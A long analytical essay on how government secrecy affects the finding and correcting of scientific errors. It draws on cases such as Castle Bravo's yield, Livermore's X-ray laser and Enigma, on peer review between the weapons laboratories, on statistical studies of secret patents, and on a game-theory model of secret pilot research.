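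The other results from the same series of tests suggest that the science was simply immature. A second Los Alamos design also far exceeded its original prediction. Livermore, working under the same secrecy but with its own designers and calculations, had not found a reliable method either. Its bomb produced about a tenth of the yield it expected.

The error in the predicted yield only partly explains the harm to people. Wind carried radioactive ash over Rongelap and other inhabited atolls, and the Americans took two days or more to evacuate over 200 islanders. The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. All 23 crew members became ill, and one died that September. The commanders knew before the test that the winds were less favourable than they had hoped. A 6-megaton explosion in the same wind would also have spread dangerous fallout, though less of it.

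Secrecy mattered much more in the aftermath. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, said little about the fallout at first, and the world learned about it mainly because the fishing boat returned to port. Japanese scientists analysed the ash, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out from their results that the bomb had produced far more radioactive material than official statements implied. The commission did not publish its map of the contaminated area until February 1955, almost a year after the test. Quist, a classification officer, thinks that unnecessary secrecy about fallout in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to destroy the commission's credibility with the public.

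Outsiders could not realistically have predicted the yield, because that took secret design details and rare equipment. Once they had a sample of the ash, though, they analysed it with ordinary radiochemistry and quickly corrected the official account of the explosion's effects.

### What case histories can establish

The simple calculation with n reviewers assumes that finding an error is enough to correct it. At Livermore and in the German uranium project, people found the error, but the process failed at a later step. The chance of a correction is f × r × a, where f is the chance that somebody finds a flaw, r is the chance that the finding reaches the person who decides, and a is the chance that this person acts on it. With a hundred reviewers who each have a 5% chance of spotting a flaw, f is 99.4%. If r and a are each 50%, the chance of a correction is only about 25%, and even a thousand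 reviewers would barely raise it.

| Case | When insiders recognised the error | When the public learned of it | Where correction failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray laser measurements | Suspected by 1984, confirmed in 1985 | November 1985 | Mostly in reaching senior officials |
| German graphite | April 1941, if Hanle's report is read that way | After the war | In the decision about cost, or in persuading officials |
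| Enigma | Partly in 1944 | 1970s | In finding the weakness |
| Castle Bravo's yield | During the test | March 1954 | In finding the missing reaction |

Secrecy can lower all three chances, but openness doesn't raise them equally. Publication adds reviewers and gives a blocked insider another way to reach officials, but it can't make an official pay for purer graphite. These cases show that such failures happen, and they refute the claim that secret programmes never find their own errors. Because historians chose them for their failures, selection bias prevents us from using them to estimate how often secret programmes fail.

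The cases also don't show how much of the trouble secrecy alone caused. Livermore had expensive tests and a famous advocate as well as classified results, and Germany had rival agencies as well as secret ciphers. The comparison between Livermore's two X-ray lasers comes closest to a controlled test, but their experiments differed in cost as well as secrecy.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people remember what they thought. GAO interviewed Livermore's scientists in late 1987 and 1988, after several disappointing tests, and acknowledged a year later that some of them might have changed their opinions again. Nobody can find out what they would have said in December 1984, when Teller wrote to Nitze. Documents from the time are better evidence, but they survive unevenly. Historians can follow the German inquiries into Enigma partly because the Allies captured German files and interrogated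 German cryptologists in 1945. The Allies were never forced to disclose the reviews of their own ciphers in this way.

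## Recruitment, careers and internal review in classified laboratories

The case histories concern particular errors that went uncorrected. Secrecy could also harm research more gradually, if able scientists avoid closed laboratories or lose touch with their field after joining one. American officials have said for decades that this happens, but have produced little data. They have also set up substitutes for open review, and the evidence about those is somewhat better.

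### Official complaints about recruitment

In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission reported that secrecy was making it harder to staff its projects. Many scientists, it said in a passage Quist quotes, thought a job there would restrict them to classified research, which they could not publish. The commission was arguing for leaving broad areas of research unclassified, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

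The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired a task force on secrecy for the Pentagon's scientific advisers, the Defense Science Board (1970), and Edward Teller was a member. The task force found that highly classified laboratories had more and more trouble recruiting "the most brilliant and capable minds". One member predicted that if this went on for another decade, American weapons research would become little better than mediocre. The task force partly blamed scientists' isolation from their peers. It thought the Pentagon could benefit from cutting the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90%.

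The task force's members were well informed, but they gave no figures for applications, rejected offers or resignations. In 1970 the Vietnam War was also turning many academics against military research, and it would have done so even if the laboratories had published everything. The task force warned that less classification would not solve all of the Pentagon's problems.

The prediction of mediocrity does not seem to have come true. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) credits designers in the later years of the Cold War with much smaller warheads and with explosives that are harder to set off by accident. (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, oversees the weapons laboratories.)

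In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, known as the Corson report. The panel argued that free communication lets scientists check new findings, saves them from repeating work and spurs them to compete for their peers' respect. It preferred "security by accomplishment", meaning staying ahead of rivals, to hiding results from them. The panel reasoned from how science works in general, so the report adds little to the evidence on recruitment.

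Some scientists would avoid nuclear weapons work even if it were more open. At a 2016 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition*, Congressman Jim Cooper remarked that some brilliant people refuse to work on nuclear weapons in any form. Paul Peercy, who had co-chaired the National Academies study, agreed.

The staffing figures that officials publish do not show how good recruits are. NNSA's *LLNL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report* (2020) records that Livermore increased its staff on one warhead programme from 40 to 100 full-time equivalents, which shows only that it could fill posts. The National Academies warned in 2015 that in about a decade the two design laboratories would have no scientists or engineers with hands-on experience of designing and testing nuclear weapons. The cause was the end of nuclear testing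 in 1992, not secrecy.

The harm depends on who refuses, so even good figures on vacancies would not settle the question. Suppose a laboratory wants to hire the ten best people it can get from a field of 1,000, ranked from 1 (best) to 1,000.

| Who refuses classified work | Number who refuse | Average rank of the ten people hired |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 5.5 |
| Half of the field, at random | 500 | about 11 |
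| 90 of the best 100, at random | 90 | about 50 |

The laboratory fills all ten posts in each case, but it does worst when only 90 people refuse. The best scientists may be the most likely to refuse, since they have the most to gain from publishing. A useful test would compare how often equally good candidates accept classified and unclassified jobs at the same laboratory for the same pay, but none of the official statements cites such a comparison.

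### Why scientists joined and stayed

Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at Los Alamos and at Sandia, the weapons laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, for her book *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990). The Los Alamos Study Group (LASG), which campaigns for nuclear disarmament, excerpts the book in *Working with Secrets*. One scientist remembered his doctoral adviser warning him that he would be lost forever to the outside world. Others said that academics refused to send drafts of their papers to people who did classified research.

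Staff could not list classified projects on a public résumé, so scientists elsewhere gradually lost track of the people who worked on them. One man said that the longer people stayed in weapons work, the harder it was to leave. Secrecy may therefore discourage staff from leaving a laboratory, as well as keeping others out. If so, a low resignation rate is poor evidence that staff are content or still good enough to be hired elsewhere.

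Loyalty may also keep people in classified laboratories. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, whom LASG also quotes, found that secrecy at Livermore made scientists feel like members of a privileged but somewhat isolated group.

Closed institutions also had a lot to offer. At the 2010 panel Waters covered, former NSA technical director Brian Snow said that the agency employed people with doctorates who did nothing but cryptography, and that the government paid for expensive equipment companies did not yet have. But protecting secrets accounts for up to half the cost of a classified development project, according to an estimate Quist repeats.

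Weapons scientists had data that outsiders could not collect. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and cleared designers could study the results. After testing stopped, the government built large experimental facilities, including the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. According to the National Academies, these facilities and the laboratories' computers attracted high-quality scientists and engineers.

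In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that the best scientists would leave the weapons laboratories if they could no longer test bombs. He opposed a test ban, so he had a motive to say this. His argument depends on good scientists tolerating secrecy for work they could do nowhere else, but his own commission had complained in 1949 that secrecy kept them away. Secrecy may have deterred some good scientists while others accepted it for the sake of the work.

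### What Hellman's colleagues told him

Secrecy discouraged some people who had never thought of joining a closed institution. Martin Hellman told the same panel that all of his colleagues had called cryptography a waste of time. They said the NSA had a massive budget and had worked on the subject for decades, so he would discover nothing it did not already know. They also said that if he did find something new, the agency would classify it.

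The colleagues had a point, since GCHQ had already discovered public-key cryptography. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) recounts that the NSA also objected to Hellman's work. Hellman had tried to avoid a conflict by asking the agency which areas to stay out of, but its staff would not tell him. In July 1977 an NSA employee named J. A. Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing such work might break arms export law.

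Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. But he advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself at a conference that October, because a court case would be harder on a young researcher than on a professor with tenure. The students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood on stage while Hellman gave their talks.

However, Hellman's colleagues overestimated how much the NSA knew. Bobby Inman, who became its director that summer, went to California to find out why academics cared about cryptography. He learned that they wanted to protect commercial computer systems, a problem the agency had not yet noticed. GCHQ had made Hellman's discovery earlier but couldn't claim it while keeping it secret, so Hellman still received credit, and he and Diffie later won the Turing Award.

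An agency's reputation can keep people out of a field even if it is undeserved, because outsiders can't check what the agency knows. Hellman ignored advice to stay out of cryptography. Anyone who followed similar advice wrote no papers on the subject, so historians can't count them. Many people were interested in cryptography once they could read about it. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, RSA's inventors received 7,000 requests for their technical report, though most probably came from curious readers rather than people about to start research.

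The NSA also lost at least one good researcher because he feared that the agency would classify his work. In 1979 Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's three inventors, applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant. The NSA offered to fund the research instead, but Adleman protested and eventually got the money from the foundation.

### Secret journals and conferences

Scientists in closed research copied many of the institutions of open science. Westwick (2000) describes in *Secret Science* a "classified community" in the American national laboratories, with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. Scientists also helped decide what could leave this community. Manley (1950), a physicist at Los Alamos, notes in *Secret science* that scientists refereed the conflict between security and openness in the atomic energy programme.

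A Defense Science Board panel (1985) examined the *Journal of Defense Research*, a secret Pentagon journal that began in 1969. The editors invited 60% of the papers, and the rest were unsolicited. The official who supervised the research contract had to clear each paper for the journal's whole readership. Referees rejected 32% of papers, asked for changes to 48% and accepted 20% as they were. About 1,200 copies went through secure channels to cleared readers. Defence contractors received 60% of the copies and the Pentagon 34%. Only 3%, or about 36 copies, went to the Department of Energy's laboratories.

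The rejection rate suggests that the referees took their job seriously, but it does not show whether they were expert enough to find subtle mistakes. The panel also did not compare the published papers with open research.

The journal also conflicted with compartmentalisation. In 1984 a Pentagon board unanimously judged it a significant security risk, because readers in one discipline were receiving secrets from others, and recommended closing it. The Defense Science Board panel replied that people working on lasers were physicists and engineers who happened to be using their skills on lasers at the time, and that they needed to communicate with others. The Pentagon kept the journal, but the panel also recommended dropping the unclassified abstracts, the only part that people without clearances could read.

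Intelligence agencies did not set up a similar journal for cybersecurity, the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering* (JSCoRE), until 2013. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity* quotes a budget document according to which researchers had previously lacked a widely recognised, high-quality secure place to publish. Officials wrote this to justify spending, so they may have exaggerated. The NSA already had its own technical journals, whose declassified titles Shamir had looked through. But if the claim is even roughly right, secret cybersecurity research went without a respected common journal for decades.

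Outsiders cannot judge the journal's quality. When somebody requested the tables of contents of its first three volumes, the NSA blacked out many of the titles.

### Two laboratories that check each other

In nuclear weapons science, a second design laboratory served as a more expensive substitute for open review. The government founded Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos and told it to pursue different designs. Teller and others also thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. According to the American Physical Society's *Secrecy and Physics*, Galison sees mistrust caused by secrecy as the underlying reason for the split.

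Livermore's first few designs failed their tests in 1953 and 1954. Peercy told Congress that the laboratories reviewed each other's work much more after that. But the National Academies found that such reviews were rarer and less formal during the Cold War than they are now. The two laboratories competed in more than 50 formal design contests, and a nuclear test showed whether a design worked. Occasionally one laboratory's experiments undermined the other's claims, as with the X-ray laser.

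Since 1992 the laboratories have had to rely on simulations, smaller experiments and review. The National Academies estimate that each of the three laboratories takes part in about 800 reviews a year, and that about half of these include nobody from outside the laboratory.

The most systematic check between Los Alamos and Livermore is an annual assessment called INWAP, which began in 2008. The director of one laboratory chooses questions about the safety, reliability and effectiveness of a warhead that the laboratory is responsible for. A team at the other laboratory studies the warhead with its own computer models and reports directly to that director. The director's own designers respond, and the director considers both views in an annual letter on the state of the weapons. NNSA reported that Livermore completed its part of this process in 2020 for four types of warhead, all Los Alamos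 designs.

The method depends on the two teams making different mistakes. Suppose each has a 10% chance of getting an answer wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time, and even then they will probably give different answers and notice the problem. If half of each team's errors come from a computer program that both use, both are wrong about 5% of the time, and usually in the same way.

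The National Academies report that some observers worry the two laboratories are becoming too alike, because staff move between them and the government encourages them to share programs and methods. Staff who move spread knowledge, but they can also bring a mistaken assumption to the only other team able to catch it.

Having two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, is expensive, and some members of a government task force privately wanted to merge them, according to an article in the Washington Monthly. Someone who favored keeping both told the magazine that the people to ask about faults in a Los Alamos project were at Livermore.

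Rivalry can also spoil a review. In the 2000s the laboratories competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by Pentagon and NNSA officials. Both designs improved, but the meeting left lasting resentment. Under INWAP, the reviewers report in private and no funding depends on what they find. Current and former directors consider this important to INWAP's success. The drawback is that the director decides what to do with the criticism, as Batzel did with Woodruff's letters.

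### Cleared outsiders

Sandia has no rival laboratory that covers the same range of work, so it depends more on individual outside reviewers. The National Academies describe a mathematical error in a safety signal for a warhead's arming and firing system. Sandia's staff and in-house reviewers all missed it, but a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found it. The US Air Force then made changes to reduce the risk.

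In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much plutonium deteriorates with age. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience suggested a better way to study the deterioration, and both laboratories adopted it. These examples fit the explanation that insiders share blind spots, since neither outsider knew more about weapons than the insiders did.

Sandia did not often use outside experts. The National Academies committee found that Sandia's reviews included fewer of them than the laboratory's written guidance called for. *Effective System Engineering Peer Reviews* (Artery, 2015), a Sandia presentation, lists "limited independent technical resources" among the constraints on the laboratory's work.

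Standing panels give outsiders a more regular role. The best-known is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances. They spend part of each summer studying classified material and writing reports on questions from government agencies, then return to their universities. *Science Against the People*, a hostile account of JASON's work during the Vietnam War, traces the group to the military's wish to keep getting help from scientists who had returned to their universities after the Second World War.

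JASON therefore helps with recruitment as well as review. Its members can keep publishing their other work, so they avoid most of the damage that a full-time classified job does to a scientist's reputation. The Defense Science Board task force wanted more such part-time help, and thought academics could give it more easily if less of the work were classified.

The record of cleared panels is good but short. The five cryptographers who examined Skipjack seem to have judged it correctly, and the American Physical Society's panel was rightly sceptical about beam weapons. But such panels usually work for a few weeks or months. The agency that wants the review normally chooses the questions and controls the information, so a panel cannot easily find flaws in projects it was not asked to examine.

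### Whether bad work went unnoticed

A young weapons designer at Los Alamos told Rosenthal that nobody reviewed his group's work. "There's no jury," he said, and people could do very bad technical work without anyone knowing. He thought his colleagues had so little contact with other scientists that they mistook the physics of 1955 for the state of the art.

This complaint came from one anonymous man, whom Rosenthal calls disgruntled and who hoped to leave. A nuclear test would also have exposed a design that didn't work. But a successful test would not have exposed outdated physics behind the design, and the National Academies committee thought that testing would have revealed few, if any, of the problems that reviewers later found. The committee also found that the two laboratories rarely reviewed each other's work formally during the Cold War, which supports part of the complaint.

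The committee was much more positive about the period after 1992, concluding that peer review at all three laboratories was generally "healthy and robust". Reviews had seldom led to major changes in direction, which the committee attributed partly to the designers' skill. It also thought the greatest benefit might come before a review starts, when designers redo their calculations and find their own mistakes. A closed laboratory can get this benefit as easily as an open one if its designers expect competent reviewers.

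The committee looked for cases in which review had failed to find a problem but reported no clear examples. Yet its account of Sandia's safety signal describes in-house reviews that missed a mathematical error, and a review that found a deteriorating part but was not rigorous enough to persuade the production team to fix it properly. The committee may have meant that no error had escaped every review, but nobody could know that. For example, if Los Alamos and Livermore have shared a wrong assumption since US nuclear testing ended in 1992, no nuclear test could have revealed it.

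The committee was not wholly independent of the weapons world either. The NNSA paid for the study, and many members had long experience in the field. Peercy told Congress that some of the scientists who reviewed the study for the National Academies did not fully support its conclusions, but the disagreement he described was about whether designers need to practise on new weapons, not about the quality of peer review. The Academies keep reviewers' comments confidential, so the House Armed Services Committee could not read them.

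The study is good evidence that the laboratories put a lot of effort into review and that people with a different background catch errors that insiders miss. It is much less informative about how many errors remain. The designer's complaint is weaker evidence, but it is compatible with the committee's verdict because he was describing the laboratory before the end of testing made formal review more important.

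### How large a closed community has to be

In his history of GCHQ's discovery, Ellis defends closed research on the grounds that professional cryptographers work in communities with enough professional interaction "to ensure quality". Whether there is enough depends on how many people inside understand the particular problem, even if the classified world as a whole is probably larger than the open one, as Galison argues. Ellis admits that his own number theory was weak, and GCHQ waited more than three years for somebody who knew enough of it.

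Suppose 200 people in the world could find a certain flaw, and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 63%. A closed community that employs 160 of them has a 55% chance, so it loses little by keeping the work secret. One that employs ten of them has a 5% chance, even if it also employs thousands of people who could not find the flaw.

Quist explains the Manhattan Project's success despite strict secrecy by noting that it included most of the world's leading nuclear scientists. Even so, General Leslie Groves, who ran it, told the Senate in 1946 that security had perhaps reduced some scientists' ability to do their best work, because there were things they did not know. The Defense Science Board task force thought the war had been unusual. By 1970 most competent technologists had at most a marginal connection to military research, so the tightest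 restrictions shut out too many of them.

Ellis's claim is therefore more plausible for block ciphers, the agencies' traditional work, than for subjects that grew up mostly in universities.

A closed research community can also become less capable over time. The scientists of the Manhattan Project had trained in open universities and knew one another's published work. Under continued secrecy, their successors would know only what they were allowed to read, and fewer outsiders would learn the subject. The Tolman Committee, which advised the government in 1945 on what to release from the project, thought there were probably good reasons to closely control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years. But it warned that doing so would weaken the United States "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years.

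The government never properly tested this forecast, because it kept weapons design secret but released much of the rest. The Defense Science Board task force reported that civilian reactor work sped up remarkably after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. That fits the committee's view, although the government was also promoting nuclear power in other ways at the time.

The balance also depends on how long a secret lasts. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and that nobody should count on keeping anything vital secret for more than one. If that is right, secrecy usually stops being useful long before it would start to cause the harm the Tolman Committee feared. But differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for 16 years after IBM discovered it, and no public record shows whether foreign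 agencies found it sooner. Openness also has a disadvantage if only one side practises it. After a conference with Soviet scientists in 1955, Seitz and the physicist Eugene Wigner warned that the United States would struggle to stay ahead if its rivals learned everything it knew and told it nothing in return.

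## Statistical studies and formal models of secrecy

Economists have compared large groups of similar inventions or scientists, some more affected than others by secrecy or a loss of access. By contrast, officials who complained about recruitment gave no figures, and historians usually pick case histories because something went wrong.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of secrecy is that governments don't choose at random which inventions to hide. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that American patents under secrecy orders in the Second World War later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. This is probably because officials picked important inventions rather than because secrecy made them more influential, so a good study has to separate the effect of secrecy from the importance of the invention.

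### Patents hidden during the Second World War

In July 1940, when American physicists were already withholding results on fission, Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. An inventor under such an order could not receive a patent or disclose the invention, and from 1941 could go to prison for up to two years for disobeying. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Nearly all the orders still in force ended on 30 November 1945.

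Gross used this common end date to separate the effect of secrecy from that of a patent's importance. An order delayed a patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years, but it hardly delayed one filed in 1945. Gross found no sign that officials changed their standards during the war, so secret patents from 1940 and 1945 should have been about equally important. The main difference between them was how long they stayed secret.

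The clearest result concerns patents whose owners had no contracts with the government's wartime research agency. Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same class and filing year, controlling for whether officials had reviewed each application. Secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than open ones to receive any citations, while those filed in 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. Differences in importance alone should have produced the same gap in both years, so Gross attributes the 12.9-point difference to the longer secrecy of the 1940 patents. About 86% of the patents in this group received at least one citation, so the effect is about 15% of that rate.

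Self-citations support this reading. A secrecy order didn't stop firms from building on their own hidden inventions, and Gross found no effect of the orders on how often firms cited their own patents.

However, the agency's contractors showed no such effect, and the difference for all patents together was only 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Looking at subgroups also makes a fluke more likely. But this pattern has a plausible explanation, since contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers.

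The citations are also an imperfect measure. Patent examiners, rather than inventors, added most of them, and the Patent Office began printing them only in 1947. They show that a later invention was closely related to an earlier one, but not that the later inventor learned from it.

Secrecy orders also changed which fields firms worked in. Among firms without research contracts, Gross compared those whose wartime patent applications in a field were almost all left public with those whose applications were all made secret. The second group's chance of patenting in that field in 1946–1950 fell by about 40 percentage points more, and the gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross doubts this because small firms reacted most, and a change in patenting strategy should have appeared mainly in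 large ones.

The orders did achieve their purpose. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. The lasting damage may have been modest. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, which suggests that secrecy prevented a few years of follow-on work but didn't suppress the ideas permanently. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after 1945, so the results don't cover nuclear weapons science.

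### Tracing the ancestors of a secret invention

Gross mostly compared long secrecy with short secrecy. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) compared secrecy with no secrecy. They studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government kept secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and later released. Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so they counted citations to the older, public patents on which each secret invention built.

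Suppose two antenna patents from 1980 have each received three citations by 1985. That year one inventor improves on the first antenna and another improves on the second, and the government keeps only the first improvement secret. If publishing an improvement leads to more inventions in the same line, the second patent should receive more citations than the first over the next few years.

The researchers matched each secret patent with open patents in the same technical class and filing year. They then took the older patents that each group cited and matched them on class, filing year and whether the owner was American. They also required the older patents to have exactly the same number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order, so that both sets had looked equally promising until then. The main analysis used orders that lasted more than three years, which left 505 older patents cited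 by secret inventions and 1,244 cited by open ones.

Both groups had received an average of 2.81 citations before the order. While it was in force, the patents behind secret inventions gained 2.33 more and the others gained 3.72. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers put the gap at 1.35 citations and describe it as a reduction of about 40%. That figure is a little high because they divide by the average of both groups. Dividing by the average for the patents behind open inventions alone gives 36%, and a statistical method designed for counts gives 29%. Five years after the secret patents came out, the gap had grown to about 2.5 citations.

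The matching makes the older patents similar, but the newer inventions could still differ. Many of the secret inventions concerned subjects such as ammunition and explosives, which few people outside the military work on, and that alone might explain a lack of follow-on inventions. The researchers tested this explanation using inventions whose secrecy orders lasted less than a year. At the time, the Patent Office published nothing until it granted a patent, typically about 23 months after filing, so these short orders hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. If the subject matter caused the gap in follow-on inventions, the gap should also have appeared for this group.

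It did not, though the result for the secrecy period is so imprecise that it's compatible with a reduction of nearly 50%. The result that also includes the five years after publication rules out a reduction of more than about 21% at the 95% confidence level, whereas the same measure shows a 45% reduction for the long orders. Subject matter is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Citations from organisations without Defense Department research contracts fell by about 72% of their average, compared with 27% for contractors. This counts against another possible explanation for the decline, that inventors kept inventing but stopped applying for patents because they feared secrecy orders. If that were the cause, citations should have fallen most among military contractors, who knew most about such orders. The result also matches Gross's finding that secrecy harmed firms outside the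 government's research programme. Contractors may have learned about secret work in other ways.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues also found a clear loss of citations from firms more than 1,000 kilometres away but not from those within 100 kilometres. This is weak evidence for their interpretation, which is that neighbours learn from one another without reading patents. Nearby firms supplied few citations to begin with, and the estimated proportional losses were 33% for distant firms and 21% for nearby ones.

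The study can't separate the effect of the missing document from the effect of the ban on discussing the invention. It also covers only secrets that the government eventually released, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply to firms that choose secrecy. They cite other work that found secrecy led companies to spend more on research, a benefit that citation counts would not capture.

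### Losing and gaining access

The First World War cut scientists off from research they had relied on. It divided most of the leading scientific countries into the Allies and the Central Powers, and Allied scientists continued to boycott their former enemies until 1926. A German journal of analytical chemistry that used to reach Harvard's library in about 26 days took about 500 days in 1917. Scientists on both sides went on publishing at home, so this wasn't secrecy in the usual sense.

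Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared fields that depended on enemy research to different degrees. Before the First World War, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to work from the opposing side, compared with 6% for American biologists. If losing access to that work harmed science, the biochemists should have suffered more. They published an estimated 33% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in line with the biologists'. Physicists in Italy, who were among the most dependent on enemy research, published an estimated 55% fewer papers than scientists who relied only on leading work from their own country.

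The decline was about twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of enemy papers as for those who had depended on the top 3%. In absolute terms, scientists of above-average productivity lost at least five times as much output as the rest. A closed institution could therefore do outsiders a lot of harm by hiding only a few results, if those results are among the best in the field.

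The war itself doesn't seem to explain the results, which remained when the researchers accounted for combat and deaths in each country and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. Hostility doesn't seem to explain the missing citations either, because scientists went on citing enemy papers from before the war.

It is harder to explain why the affected scientists had not caught up by 1930, even though by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war. The interruption may have done lasting damage, or something else may have held these fields back. The comparison with government secrecy is also imperfect because both sides lost access to each other's work, whereas an agency like the NSA can read everything outsiders publish.

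Mouse genetics provides evidence of the effects of better access. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice for research. To use them, academics had to buy costly licences and send the company annual progress reports. According to the American Economic Association, agreements that the US National Institutes of Health signed with DuPont in 1998 and 1999 replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

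*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research using the mice covered by these agreements with research using other engineered mice. Work on the covered mice increased, mainly because scientists took it in more varied directions. The published version also reports that new researchers entered the field and that the number of newly created mice didn't fall, although easier access could have weakened the incentive to create them. Among these studies, the finding about new researchers comes closest to measuring talent flow. But the methods were already public, so the agreements changed their price and DuPont's control over them without changing their secrecy.

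| Setting | What differed | Sample | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patents, 1940–1945 | Length of secrecy | About 125,000 patents whose owners had no wartime research contracts | Patents with the longest secrecy about 13 points less likely to receive any citation | No effect for contractors or for all patents together |
| US patents, 1982–2000 | Secrecy or publication | 1,749 older patents that the newer ones cited | About 30–40% fewer citations | Secret inventions may have differed in other ways |
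| Scientists after 1914 | Dependence on enemy research | 8,734 scientists | 33% fewer papers for American biochemists, relative to biologists | Wartime loss of access, not secrecy |
| Engineered mice, late 1990s | Cost and conditions of use | Mice linked to published papers | More follow-on research, in more directions | Methods were already public |

### The missing measure of error

None of these studies measured how many results were wrong or how long the errors lasted. A field might publish 100 papers a year, 10 of them wrong, and then publish only 67 after losing access to foreign research. The paper count falls by a third whether 3 or 30 of those 67 are wrong. Citation counts don't help much either, because scientists also cite papers to correct them.

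Less follow-on work should mean slower correction, since people often discover a mistake when they try to build on it. If each follow-on project has a 5% chance of exposing a certain flaw, ten projects together have a 40% chance of exposing it. If follow-on work drops by 40%, the six remaining projects have a 26% chance. This is only an inference from the citation counts, and it would fail if the missing projects wouldn't have tested the original result anyway.

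Gross's wartime patents could support a more direct study. Thousands of secret inventions became public within a few years, alongside open inventions from the same fields. Engineers could sample both groups and check how many inventions worked as described. This would still miss inventions that owners abandoned while they were secret. By 1979, a quarter of the secret applications Gross identified had not become patents, either because their owners had abandoned them or because they were still secret.

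### A model in which secrecy helps

Secretive agencies have also produced radical inventions, such as the reconnaissance satellite. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) use game theory to ask whether secrecy contributed to this. They focus mainly on secrecy between researchers and their own managers. They argue that agencies need this internal secrecy to keep secrets from foreigners, because every additional person who knows a secret could leak it. In their model, the need-to-know rules that make errors harder to spot are also a source of new ideas.

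The model has two players, a researcher and a manager. The researcher has an idea and can ask permission for a pilot study, run one in secret or drop the idea. The pilot gives evidence of the idea's value and may also improve it. The manager then decides whether to put the idea into use. Both want the agency to succeed, but both also fear blame, for instance for wasting money or experimenting on people without their consent. Whoever authorises a step takes the full blame for it, and the other player takes only a fraction x of that blame.

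Let k be the political cost of the pilot and c the cost of putting the idea into use, and suppose they are the same for both players. Let λ be the chance that the pilot persuades the manager, and V the average value of an idea that has done so. The manager would approve an open pilot only if

λ(V − c) > k

The researcher will run a secret one if

λ(V − xc) > k

Suppose the idea has a 25% chance of passing the pilot and would then be worth 16 on average, but would be worth nothing on average if the agency used it untested. Let k = 3, c = 6 and x = 0.2. The manager expects a benefit of 0.25 × (16 − 6) = 2.5 from an open pilot, which is less than the cost of 3, and refuses. The researcher expects 0.25 × (16 − 1.2) = 3.7 and runs the pilot in secret. If it succeeds, the manager approves the idea because the cost of testing is already sunk.

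The players disagree about the pilot even though they have the same goals and face the same penalties. With an open pilot, the manager would take all the blame for both running it and using the idea. Secrecy shifts most of the blame for the pilot to the researcher, while the manager still takes most of the blame for using the idea.

The manager also benefits from the secret pilot. His expected gain is 2.5 minus his share of the pilot's cost (0.2 × 3), or 1.9. If he found out about the pilot, he would have to stop it and gain nothing, or approve it and take the blame. Joseph and Poznansky show that a manager may therefore choose not to check on the researcher even if checking is free and completely reliable.

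The result holds only if ignorance is a good excuse. If x were two-thirds or more in this example, the researcher would gain nothing from running the pilot, and secrecy would make no difference. Joseph and Poznansky think the excuse works better in intelligence agencies than in other public bodies, because the public expects ordinary managers to know what their staff are doing.

The research also has to be controversial. If the pilot's political cost were 2 instead of 3, the manager would approve it openly. Joseph and Poznansky identify two kinds of idea that need secrecy. The first kind is so novel that nobody can tell whether it would do good or harm, and a pilot could settle the question. The second is very promising, but testing it would expose the manager to severe blame. Their two main examples are CORONA, the American reconnaissance satellite, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to develop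 mind control.

Joseph and Poznansky predict that agencies will reject more ideas after secret pilots than after open ones, but that the few successes will be more radical. Selection bias makes this hard to test, because a success such as a satellite eventually becomes known, while a failed pilot may leave no public record.

Researchers can also get this kind of freedom without secrecy. In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues use a model in which early research goes best when scientists control their own agenda, as many academics do. An agency could copy this by letting staff run small pilots without approval and protecting them from blame if the pilots fail. This would be harder for research the public would find shocking.

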